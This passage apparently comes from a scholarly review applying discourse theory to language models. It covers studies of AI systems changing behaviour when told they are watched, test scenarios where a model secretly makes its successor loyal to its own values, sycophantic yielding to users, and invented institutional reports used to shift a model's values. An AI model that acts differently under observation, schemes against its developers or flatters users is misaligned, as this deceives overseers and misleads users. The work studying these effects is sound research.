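The odds are 3/7 × 8 in the first case and 3/7 × 4/3 in the second, so the sentence raises the probability above 30 percent in both. But if strategic writers used the sentence exactly as often as sincere ones, it would carry no information, and the probability would stay at 30 percent.

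Openly strategic text therefore does little harm to the prediction, however much of it there is, because, like an advertisement, it is easy to recognize. The harm comes from what Habermas calls concealed strategic action, especially manipulation, which copies the signs that would otherwise distinguish sincere writers.

Longer texts may help, since a pattern of conduct is harder to fake than a single sentence. Habermas held that speakers prove their sincerity mostly by acting consistently. Suppose that 40 percent of sincere writers, but only 5 percent of strategic ones, also mention something that weakens their own case, and that within each group this is equally likely whether or not they use the first cue. Finding this second cue as well then multiplies the odds that the writer is sincere by eight, which raises the probability from 36 percent to 82 percent.

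The example leaves out systematically distorted communication, in which people deceive themselves. Anna believed she was only asking, and she got eleven Saturdays. She would write "just say no" and mean it, so her messages belong among the 300 sincere ones. A model that learned to continue sincere writers perfectly would also learn to continue Anna, down to "I knew I could rely on you." Her messages show the same good faith as those of a nurse whose colleagues really are free to refuse. The two nurses differ in their colleagues' position, which the messages may never mention. So the critics' point about inequality would hold even if a model could spot every liar.

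### Whether a model has any orientation to inherit

In *AI Enters Public Discourse* (2024), the philosopher Paolo Monti uses Habermas's theory to argue that continuing a writer's text is quite different from taking part in communication. Much of his argument rests on the three validity claims. A speaker relies on her dealings with the natural world when she claims truth, on social relationships she shares with her hearers when she claims rightness, and on her own inner life when she claims sincerity. When Anna writes to a colleague that her brother is moving house and she would like Saturday off, she has seen the boxes, she works with the colleague, and she wants the day off. A model that produces the same message draws on sentences by other people. It doesn't work with the colleague and, as far as anyone knows, has no wish for the day off.

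Monti concludes that these systems have only a "structurally derivative" communicative competence, which depends on the people who wrote the training text and could have answered for it. The systems also cannot revise the rules they run on, which developers set and often do not disclose. In his words, they participate in discourse "but not in communicative action".

Monti doesn't think this makes models mere tools. Habermas wrote that a shared stock of language and symbols, which he called the objective mind, shapes each person's brain as she grows up. Monti points out that models learn from the written part of this stock, so they inherit something. But a child becomes answerable for what she says by growing up among people who hold her to it, and a model has no such upbringing. Monti finds a partial precedent in Habermas's remarks on animals, which take part in human dealings although only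 the humans bear responsibility. Monti wants people who bring a model's words into a debate to disclose their source and answer any challenge to them.

Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, partly revises this account. He adopts the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, what a speaker knows of a language, and performance, what she produces. He now calls chatbots "linguistic machines", which give communicative performances without full communicative competence. He also takes up research suggesting that a model is less like a person with steady values than like a superposition of cultural perspectives, and that a suitable context can bring out any of them. This is close to the mixture of writers that Kang and his co-workers describe.

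If Monti is right, the inheritance claim fails at its second step, because a system can master language without mastering the practice of answering for what it says. The reversed claim fails for the same reason, since strategic action in Habermas's sense is also an attitude towards a hearer, and on this view a model takes no attitudes.

A scam email can empty a pensioner's bank account whether or not the system that wrote it had any attitude towards her. Foucault's idea of a strategy that nobody need have intended fits this case better than Habermas's vocabulary does. Monti himself worries that chatbots influence how users understand their own needs, in line with ends that other people have chosen.

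Part of his case has also weakened. In 2024 he wrote that models have no actions beyond their writing, so nobody could check their claims to be sincere against their conduct. Developers now run models as agents that send messages and change files. If an agent reports that it left a file alone, its user can check the file. This provides the consistency test on which Habermas mostly relied, though it doesn't give the agent an inner life.

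In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without Habermas. He draws on the American philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom asserting something means taking on a commitment that others may challenge. Fenoglio argues that in an exchange with a model, only the person takes on such a commitment. She judges whether the output is correct and bears responsibility for it, and the output counts as a reason only if she treats it as one. A more capable model would not change this, he argues, because the criterion is the place a speaker holds in a practice, and "no behavioral evidence can satisfy a positional criterion". He leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a place.

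That means no experiment can refute his argument, and also that it can't be used to predict what a model will do. A person can accept everything Monti and Fenoglio say and still need to know whether models' text tends to inform people or to influence them strategically.

### Persuasion on ChangeMyView

ChangeMyView is a forum on Reddit where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Posters who change their minds award the successful commenter a mark called a delta. In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2025) used posts on social and political subjects from before 2016, when no language model could have written the comments. They gave the posts to three models with the line "You have one chance to change my view" and collected one reply per post from each. Then they ran classifiers, programs that label text, on the replies and the human comments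 to detect nine social intents, including sharing knowledge, expressing trust, offering support and pointing to similarity.

Nearly all the models' replies expressed trust, often by opening with "I understand your perspective". Trust was the second rarest intent among the human comments that had earned a delta. Those successful comments differed from unsuccessful ones mainly in knowledge and similarity, and their odds of conveying knowledge were 84 percent higher. The models' replies were weaker on both, and their odds of conveying knowledge were 47 percent lower than those of the successful human comments.

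The two researchers also showed crowdworkers 100 of the posts, each with a successful human comment and a reply from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. Three workers judged each pair. For 83 percent of the pairs, the majority thought the model's reply was more likely to change the poster's mind.

The phrase "I understand your perspective" signals good faith but takes no effort to produce, and these models attached it to almost everything. A reader who knew this would give it no weight. However, it isn't clear that the phrase swayed the crowdworkers, who preferred the model's reply about as often when it relied on trust alone as when it also offered knowledge.

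Dönmez and Falenska present such intents as communicative action, but for Habermas that depends on the purpose of the phrase. A phrase is strategic if it is meant to lower the reader's guard and would stop working once the writer admitted this. The experiment can't show whether a model tends to use such phrases on its own, because the researchers gave the models the goal of changing someone's view.

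The study can't show where the habit came from, either, because all three models had already been tuned. Trust is rare in successful human comments, which suggests that tuning is responsible, but the researchers would need to run untuned versions of the same models to find out. The models are also old. The researchers collected the replies in December 2024 from GPT-3.5-turbo and from versions of Llama 2 and Mistral with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Finally, the crowdworkers were guessing how somebody else would react, and nobody measured whether a model's reply changed anyone's mind.

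### Debating under observation

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, say they have found behaviour in models that matches strategic action. They ran 100 debates on whether artificial intelligence has consciousness. In each one, four agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 spoke in turn for ten rounds. Every debate began with one of five notices, and each notice introduced 20 debates:

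- University researchers are monitoring and evaluating the agents.
- Observers whose institution the notice doesn't name are doing so.
- An automated auditing system is doing so, and no humans are watching.
- Nobody is monitoring the debate.
- The intended audience is university researchers, who will not monitor it.

The researchers measured variety of vocabulary by dividing the number of different words by the total number of words. Between the first round and the last, this ratio rose by 24.9, 24.2, 22.2, 20.6 and 17.7 percent, in the order of the list. The differences among the five notices were statistically significant overall (p = 0.031), but when the researchers compared the notices two at a time, only monitoring by the university and the audience that didn't monitor differed significantly. The difference between monitored and unmonitored debates in the paper's title could be due to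 chance. The evidence for a difference in length was firmer, though the difference was small. Messages for the passive audience averaged 1,239 characters, and the rest averaged about 1,200.

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo call this pattern "functional strategic action" because the agents adapt the form of what they write to its expected reception, regardless of what, if anything, goes on inside them. But adapting to an audience is not enough to make an act strategic in Habermas's sense. A nurse who chooses her words carefully at an inquest may simply want the coroner to understand her. By the researchers' reading, the agents argued for the same range of positions at the same level under every notice. They had nothing to gain by hiding an opinion, and no one was misled.

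A model trained on text by many writers would also change its style after a notice of assessment, even if it had no aim in doing so. In human writing, formal prose usually follows a notice that examiners will assess something, and a model that has learned this pattern will continue such a notice formally.

The measure also has a weakness, because the ratio of different words to all words normally falls as a text gets longer. The debates with the smallest rise had the longest messages, so length may account for part of the difference. Xu and colleagues found that length also accounts for part of people's apparent tendency to echo the powerful.

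The replication also looks odd. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo report two independent runs of four of the notices. Given how much their debates vary, the averages of two sets of 20 should typically differ by a point or two, but three of the four match to the first decimal place. That needs an explanation before anyone counts the second run as confirmation. The experiment should also be repeated with other models and with a topic other than the nature of AI.

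### Changing the training text

These experiments with debates and forum replies used finished chatbots. To learn what training text does, researchers have to change the text and train new models from scratch, which is expensive. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with 6.9-billion-parameter models to find out whether what people write about AI affects how an AI behaves. If novels, news stories and safety research mostly describe machines that deceive their makers, a model that has to write as "an AI assistant" might imitate those machines.

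Researchers trained four models on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of mostly web text. They left the text unchanged for the first model and removed documents that mention AI, about 9 percent of the total, for the second. For the other two, they kept all the text and added synthetic news articles, lectures, research papers and science fiction, which made up roughly 1 percent of the text. One model's synthetic documents showed AI systems doing harmful things in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them behaving well, often after considering and rejecting the harmful option.

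The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its own successor. It can pass on the goals that its developers specified, or secretly make the successor loyal to its own values. The researchers wrote synthetic documents to match 2,671 of the questions and held back the other 1,503, to see whether any effect would carry over. This is how often each model chose the harmful action before tuning, in percent:

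| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45 | 40 |
| Documents about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

A model that chose at random would score 50, so the rise from 45 to 51 only reached chance level. It also didn't carry over to the held-back questions. The fall to 9 and 6 was large and did carry over. Removing ordinary writing about AI also lowered the rate, by 14 points on one set and 18 on the other.

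These results are strong evidence against the argument based on how much of the text is strategic. Adding about 1 percent more text cut the harmful choices by four fifths, even though all the advertisements, propaganda and flattery remained in the training data. In terms of the formula, the added documents changed which kind of character the model treats as likely once somebody tells it that it is an AI assistant.

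But Tice and colleagues varied stories about deception, and the documents they added describe openly what an AI did and why. The experiment doesn't test what a model learns from writers who hide their purpose, as in a deceptive letter, and the invented example depends on that case.

Their method has limits, most of which they point out. Choosing between two written options is much simpler than acting on a goal over a long task. They trained each model only once, and the models are far smaller than commercial ones. The added documents also lowered the average score across seven tests of general ability by two to four points.

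Tuning reduced the differences but did not remove them. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the tuned model that had read the unchanged text made harmful choices 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the one that had read about well-behaved AI. The model that had read stories of bad behaviour also did better after tuning than the one that had read the unchanged text. The researchers suggest that a model which has learned clearly what bad behaviour looks like may be easier to train out of it. If so, deleting every manipulative text from the training material might be a mistake.

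They also tested their method against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrowly unsafe material, such as insecure code, may start to behave badly in unrelated matters. The stories about well-behaved AI gave no protection against this, so a small amount of bad text late in training may undo what a larger amount of good text did earlier.

### Early text, late text and invented reports

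Experiments have given conflicting results on when the added text has to appear in training. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding their documents near the end. After tuning, the model that had seen them throughout training chose the harmful action 13.2 percent of the time, compared with 15.2 percent for one that saw them only in the last 1 percent.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found otherwise. They had another model write short reflections on about a tenth of the training documents, based on a written list of values they call a constitution. Each reflection is written in the first person, in the voice of an assistant, and comments on what the document has said up to that point. The researchers added reflections to every document that a classifier marked as harmful and to an equal amount of harmless text. In the middle of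 a swindler's sales script, for example, the model in training might read a few sentences explaining what is wrong with it.

The models trained on these reflections from the beginning made better choices in moral dilemmas that were not in their training data. They ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the others ranked learning and creativity highest. Adding the same reflections only in the final stage of pretraining did not produce this improvement, and neither did leaving out the harmful documents. The advantage of starting early grew from about 4 percentage points in models with 1.7 billion parameters to 19 in models with 3 billion, which had also trained on five times as much text. Adding the reflections late was enough, however, to help models resist users who try to trick them into helping with something harmful.

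The two teams' results may be compatible. Tice and his co-workers wrote documents about the kinds of scenario they later tested, whereas the other experiment tested dilemmas that its reflections weren't written to address. Text seen late in training may be enough to teach a model what to do in familiar cases, while text seen early may be necessary for it to extend a value to new ones. This is only a guess, because the experiments also differ in size, tests and types of document.

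Two studies show that a disposition can depend on the training that follows. Minder and colleagues found that the gains shrank when later tuning used ordinary answers instead of answers in the same voice as the reflections. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained an existing eight-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 documents that link compassion for animals with good results. It scored 77 percent on a 26-question test, against 40 percent for a model trained on questions and answers instead. The comparison was uneven because the documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 further training examples on unrelated subjects.

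How Brazilek and Tidmarsh produced those documents bears more directly on strategic text than their main result does. Another model wrote the documents as institutional reports and policy papers, using a template that drew on a list of 50 institutions. The documents presented concern for animal welfare as something that competent organizations naturally have, without ever saying that anyone ought to care about animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh report that appeals to trusted institutions were especially effective.

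This fits Bourdieu's view that words get their force from the recognized position of the speaker. The documents were also clearly written for strategic ends, since they were presented as reports to colleagues but were meant to change the model. Monti would add that nobody was deceived, because a model in training is not a hearer. But if invented reports attributed to respectable bodies can move a model towards compassion, people with worse aims can publish similar reports and wait for a developer to collect them.

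None of these experiments varied how often writers fake good faith. A team could do so by adding an equal number of strategic letters to two copies of the same training text. In one copy, the letter writers would say what they want from the start. In the other, they would open as sincere writers do and apply pressure only after a refusal. The team would train a model on each copy, give both models a new, friendly request that has just been refused, and count how often each continues with pressure. If the invented example is a fair guide, the second model would do so much more often. A model with 1.7 billion parameters would be affordable for a first attempt, but the benefit of early text in Minder's experiment was small at that size and large at the next, so finding no difference would be weak evidence that larger models would show none.

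## Power in the tuning of models and in machine-made consensus

Pretraining gives a model many ways of writing, and tuning makes a few of them its usual manner. A developer's staff and hired raters decide which ones. The staff select the data and write the guidelines, and the raters judge which of two replies is better. So the critics' case also applies to AI in a way that doesn't involve manipulative text. If unequal standing affects which reasons sound reasonable in a staff meeting, it may also affect which replies sound helpful to raters.

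### How a majority taste becomes a manner of speaking

In preference training, a rater reads two replies to the same message and marks the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a reward model, a program that scores replies, and then adjust the language model to write replies that score higher. They also penalize the language model for moving too far from the pretrained model.

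Hua and Raley (2026), in *Optimization Is Not All You Need*, point out that the ideal result of this procedure is the pretrained model with its probabilities reweighted by the scores. In the usual version, for two replies A and B,

tuned odds of A = pretrained odds of A × (raters' odds of preferring A)^(1/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose Ben tells a chatbot about his eleven Saturdays, and the pretrained model is equally likely to answer gently or bluntly. If 60 percent of raters prefer the gentle answer, their odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. With β at 1, the tuned model answers gently 60 percent of the time. With β at 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, and it answers gently 98 percent of the time. Four raters in ten preferred the blunt answer, and hardly any user will ever see it, although no rater intended that.

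Real training stops short of the ideal result, so the example shows the direction of the effect but not its size. Hua and Raley use the narrowing to extend Bourdieu's account of "legitimate language". Bourdieu argued that the standard form of a language is the variety that dominant groups speak. Academies codify it and schools enforce it, until people who speak differently come to hear their own speech as faulty. Hua, who works at the AI company Scale AI, and Raley, a literary scholar, think that reward models and written guidelines have taken over the schools' role. Developers recruit raters from labour markets that favour educated English speakers, and the raters' taste then becomes the standard of good writing for everyone.

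They think the new arrangement is worse in that it "admits no appeal because it cannot hear one". People could argue with schoolmasters and editors, and over time they won some of the arguments, as when everyday languages became literary ones. But a dictionary can't hear an appeal either, so people took their complaints to its editors, and rating guidelines have authors too. The more important difference is that anyone could read the dictionary, whereas outsiders seldom see the scores or the instructions to raters.

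The argument about correct speech rests mostly on history and analogy. In a small test, reported in *The problem of alignment*, Hristova, Magee and Soldatic (2024) asked ChatGPT to act as an editor on fragments of James Joyce's *Ulysses* and examined how it corrected language it treated as anomalous. Because an editor's job is to correct, the test shows what the model treats as an error but not where it learned to do so. Finding out whether the raters' taste made the difference would require giving the same fragments to one model before and after preference training.

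### Confession without a penitent

Pastoral power is Foucault's term for a kind of government he traced to the Christian pastor, who cares for each member of the flock and so needs to know what each is thinking. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) sees the same thing in Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticizes and revises its own drafts using a list of written principles, and developers then train it on the results. Fukui compares the self-criticism to confession, and the disposition it produces to the obedience of a monk who comes to experience his superior's will as his own. He argues that nobody can resist a rule they can't tell apart from their own character, and that a model trained this way can't object to its rules without breaking them.

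Fukui is a forensic psychiatrist, and the idea comes from his work with sexual offenders. Some of them learn to explain exactly why their acts were wrong, in words that satisfy every criterion for "insight", but the conditions for reoffending remain. "Iatrogenesis" in the title means harm caused by a treatment.

His evidence comes from 262 simulations in which groups of agents, running on four commercial models, interacted. In 141 of them, a filter censored the agents' messages, either visibly or invisibly. Invisible censorship produced more of what he calls collective pathological excitation in seven of eight combinations of model and language. In the other 121, he varied how elaborate the safety instructions were. The most elaborate version gave the agents a set of principles and told them to check everything they wrote against it. As the instructions became more elaborate, the agents complied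 outwardly, but their private monologues more often both affirmed the rules and expressed conflict with them. The largest difference between two conditions was more than four standard deviations, which is very large.

These experiments show that filters and instructions change what groups of agents write, but they don't show what preference training does, because Fukui changed the prompts and filters and left the models as their developers had tuned them. The monologues also have a simpler explanation, which is that a model trained on human writing will probably produce scruples when told to examine its conscience. To test the claim about training, researchers would need to train two copies of a model, one with self-criticism and one without, and put both in the same simulation.

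The comparison with confession has another weakness in Foucault's own terms, because he distinguished power over free subjects from the capacity to shape things. Unless a model is a subject who could do otherwise, tuning it is a way of shaping a thing. In that case, the developer exercises power over users rather than over the model, because the tuned model helps to steer their questions, drafts and decisions.

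Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, apply Foucault to the users. They describe a cycle of power and knowledge:

1. Only wealthy institutions can afford to train powerful models.
2. These institutions decide what counts as "helpful" and "harmful", and so which of the views in the training text a model repeats.
3. The models spread those views very widely, and the views come to seem normal.
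4. This strengthens the institutions that chose them.

Developers have admitted much of the second step. The OpenAI researchers who introduced preference training for chatbots in 2022 wrote that no system could match everyone's preferences at once, and that theirs matched "a specific human reference group". Anthropic has acknowledged that developers play an "outsized role" in choosing a model's principles. Peter and Devlin's paper is conceptual, so they have less evidence for the later steps. They would need to show that users' opinions move towards the developer's, and that the developer gains power as a result.

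Hiring more varied raters may not break the cycle. Peter and Devlin cite research in which raters under pressure to meet targets put what they thought the client wanted ahead of their own judgment. A rater from Ben's background who needs the work may therefore mark replies the way he thinks someone from Anna's would.

### A partner that always gives way

Besides the developer's taste, tuning also reinforces people's preference for hearing that they are right. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) describes earlier findings that human raters, and reward models trained on their choices, sometimes prefer a well-written reply that agrees with a user to a correct one that doesn't. Reweighting can turn even a slight preference for agreement into a strong habit, which researchers call sycophancy.

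Suppose Anna, a nurse, asks a chatbot whether colleagues should help one another, and it warmly agrees. Ben, another nurse, asks it whether he is entitled to his weekends, and it warmly agrees with him too. A researcher who pooled the replies would find both views and might call the system balanced, even though neither nurse has come across the other's view. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this "sycophantic consensus" and argue that developers will miss it if they measure only the whole range of replies.

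The chatbot's agreement is false in Habermas's sense, because it would also have agreed with the opposite view and so did not accept Anna's for a reason. Yet Anna may go back to the ward thinking that her argument has passed a test.

Vishwarupe and colleagues want models to bring disagreement to light, and they name three ways of doing so:

- *Scoping* means marking the limits of a view. The chatbot could tell Ben that it has heard only his side.
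- *Signalling* means pointing out a conflict of values. It could tell Anna that a junior colleague may not feel free to refuse her.
- *Repair* means changing position for a reason and not under pressure. It could change its answer if Anna mentions that she has taken nine of Ben's night shifts, but not because she is annoyed.

Vishwarupe and colleagues tried out a measure of repair on two models, with 198 cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 for GPT-4o. On contested questions, both models tended to move towards the user's view and scored low on the quality of their reasons for moving. The test was small, and newer models have since replaced both. The score also depends on somebody's judgment of what counts as a principled reason, and the researchers ask whose judgment that should be.

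They blame the way developers collect preferences. Raters favour replies that soothe a displeased user, so training rewards giving in, and the team sees no straightforward way to train against this with the same data. That may be too pessimistic, since raters could compare whole conversations under guidelines that tell them to mark down a change of mind that no new argument prompted. But a model that holds its ground can also be wrong, and would then be harder for a tired user to resist, so whoever writes the guidelines has to decide when a model should stand firm.

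### The Habermas Machine

A sycophantic model produces a separate false agreement with each user. In *Science* in 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and his colleagues at Google DeepMind presented the "Habermas Machine", which was designed to produce a single agreement that a whole group could share. They named it after Habermas because, they wrote, he had proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree.

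Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, describes the procedure, which uses two language models, one to draft statements and one to predict how much each group member will agree with a draft.

1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. The system drafts several group statements, guided by the predictions.
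3. The participants privately rank the drafts, and the system combines the rankings to choose a winner.
4. Each participant writes a comment on the winning statement, and the system uses the comments to draft revised versions.
5. The participants rank these, and the winner becomes the group's statement.

Tessler and his colleagues tested the system with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants agreed with its statements more than with human mediators' statements, and found the system's clearer, more informative and less biased. The researchers repeated the experiment in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the population. They argued that such a system could avoid the biases of human mediators, win wide agreement without alienating minorities, and help people discuss politics and resolve conflicts.

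The case for machine-made consensus is stronger than some critics allow. In the experiments on talking time, a lone woman among four men got less than an equal share of the conversation. In machine-made consensus, nobody can interrupt her or talk for longer than she does. Ben could write that the manager's power over his appraisal makes it hard to object to a schedule, which he would never say in front of eleven colleagues.

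The main result is less surprising than it looks, however, because the system chooses drafts by predicted agreement and the researchers then measured agreement. A human mediator has no such predictions to consult. High agreement also doesn't show why people agreed. Palomo Hernández objects that participants never argue with one another. They can comment on a statement, but Ben can't ask who wanted a certain sentence in it, and nobody has to defend it to him. The procedure comes close to meeting the presupposition of equal voice by removing the questions and answers that equal voice was meant to serve.

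The primary source for Habermas's objection to Google's "Habermas Machine" is an article in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* of 16 April 2025, published in English as "Habermas vs. Google. Not in His Name". According to a blog post about the article, *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025), he complained that the company was apparently using his name for promotion and that the researchers had misunderstood his theory. The European Cultural Foundation's *The Public Thinker and the Private Platform* (2025) confirms that he had not approved the use of his name. Google DeepMind replied that it did not intend to use the name for any future project or service. According to an obituary in the Bulgarian publication *Banker*, Habermas also thought that people could hardly delegate the resolution of their conflicts to a machine.

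The misunderstanding is probably about what agreement is for. In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) argue that Habermas treats consensus as a precondition of discourse, not its goal. That goes too far, since he called reaching understanding the inherent end of language. But he meant agreement based on reasons. Wide acceptance can be a sign of such agreement, but a system that searches for the wording most people will accept can find wording they accept without being convinced by reasons.

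Oleart and Palomo Hernández also report that the designers have used the system only in experiments and say they don't intend to release it to the public. The questions it raises apply to any program that summarizes what a group thinks.

### What Mouffe would ask of a group statement

Suppose the ward uses such a system to agree on Saturday shifts. One draft reads, "We all agree that Saturday shifts should be shared fairly, with flexibility for personal circumstances." Anna ranks it first because she takes "flexibility" to mean that colleagues swap shifts as friends do, and Ben ranks it first because he takes "fairly" to mean no more than one Saturday in three. Another draft reads, "Some of us find it hard to refuse senior colleagues." The system predicts that the senior nurses will dislike this one, so the group may never see it.

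The winning statement fits Mouffe's idea of hegemony well. One view of the ward, in which there is no conflict between senior and junior staff, appears as everybody's view. Ben would find it hard to raise the matter next month, because the manager can point out that Ben ranked the statement first.

Mouffe would also look at how the questions were chosen. A language model generated them from a few examples, and the designers removed those likely to provoke extremist or offensive comments. They had to draw a line somewhere, but on her account drawing it was a political decision. Oleart and Palomo Hernández, who draw on Mouffe, add that a model asked for "potentially divisive" questions will produce ones about existing disputes. It won't produce a question about an arrangement that everyone takes for granted, such as Clara's Saturdays with the children.

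They conclude that democrats should give up such tools and build up parties, trade unions and social movements. Mouffe's theory doesn't require giving up the tools. She accepts temporary compromises, so she objects to a statement that is taken as the view of the whole group. The same software could draft the sharpest version of each side's case, or print a dissent beneath the majority's statement, as courts do. The designers would have to reward it for something other than agreement.

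A few months after the *Science* article, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), most of them also at Google DeepMind, questioned its premise in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They reject the view that a society has some deep shared objective and that every disagreement comes down to misunderstanding, and they cite the *Science* article as an example of it. Their own view, for which they cite Mouffe, is that people with conflicting aims live together because they have ways of resolving conflicts. The criticism isn't quite fair to Tessler and his colleagues, since people can accept a common statement without sharing a deep objective. But the two views call for different tools, one that searches for common wording and one that helps people live together when there isn't any.

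### Written rules, and who can contest them

Developers can also use tuning to correct the faults that the critics find in human talk. Reweighting can't favour a reply that the pretrained model would never write, but it can make a rare one common. Suppose the model gives a frank answer only 5 percent of the time. If 70 percent of raters prefer it and β is 0.2, the tuned model gives it about 78 percent of the time. So tuning can make honest replies common even if only some human writing is honest, as long as raters recognize the honesty.

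Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models is an attempt at this. Anthropic writes that Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive the people it talks to, even with white lies. Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's reason, and should appeal to their emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Anthropic adds a test for manipulation: if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This is close to Habermas's test for hidden strategy.

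The document also allows Claude to disagree openly with Anthropic, which counts against Fukui's claim that a model trained on principles can't object without breaking them. He could reply that a permitted objection is only a subtler kind of obedience. But then no behaviour could count against his theory, and he would be like the doctor in Foucault's history of confession, who decides what the patient's words really mean.

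A published rule lets outsiders compare a model's conduct with what the developer promised, which they can't do with unwritten taste, though it doesn't prove that the model follows the rule. Raters and automated judges still have to apply it. When Ben asks about his eleven Saturdays, they have to decide whether "she is using you" is frank or unkind, which again raises the critics' question about whose manners count as reasonable.

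Contesting the rule itself is harder. Peter and Devlin recount an experiment in which about 1,000 Americans helped write an alternative to an earlier version of Anthropic's principles. Anthropic acknowledged that the two lists overlapped little, and adopted one of the principles the public had voted for. The exercise resembles the ward manager's "Any objections?", although Anthropic was open about the result. In Fraser's terms, the participants were a weak public, because they could give their opinions but Anthropic made the decision.

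Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy*, examined four frameworks for teaching people about AI, from the US Department of Labor, Penn State University, UNESCO, and the European Commission with the OECD. All four teach people to use AI carefully, but none gives substantial attention to how people might help govern it.

Peter and Devlin would let communities adapt models to their own uses, partly with open models, whose parameters anyone can download. They point out that rules suited to a chatbot that advises voters may not suit a character in a video game. A nurses' union could tune a model on its members' views of what a fair request sounds like. It would then have to choose which members rate the replies, and Ben would want to know whether Anna was one of them.
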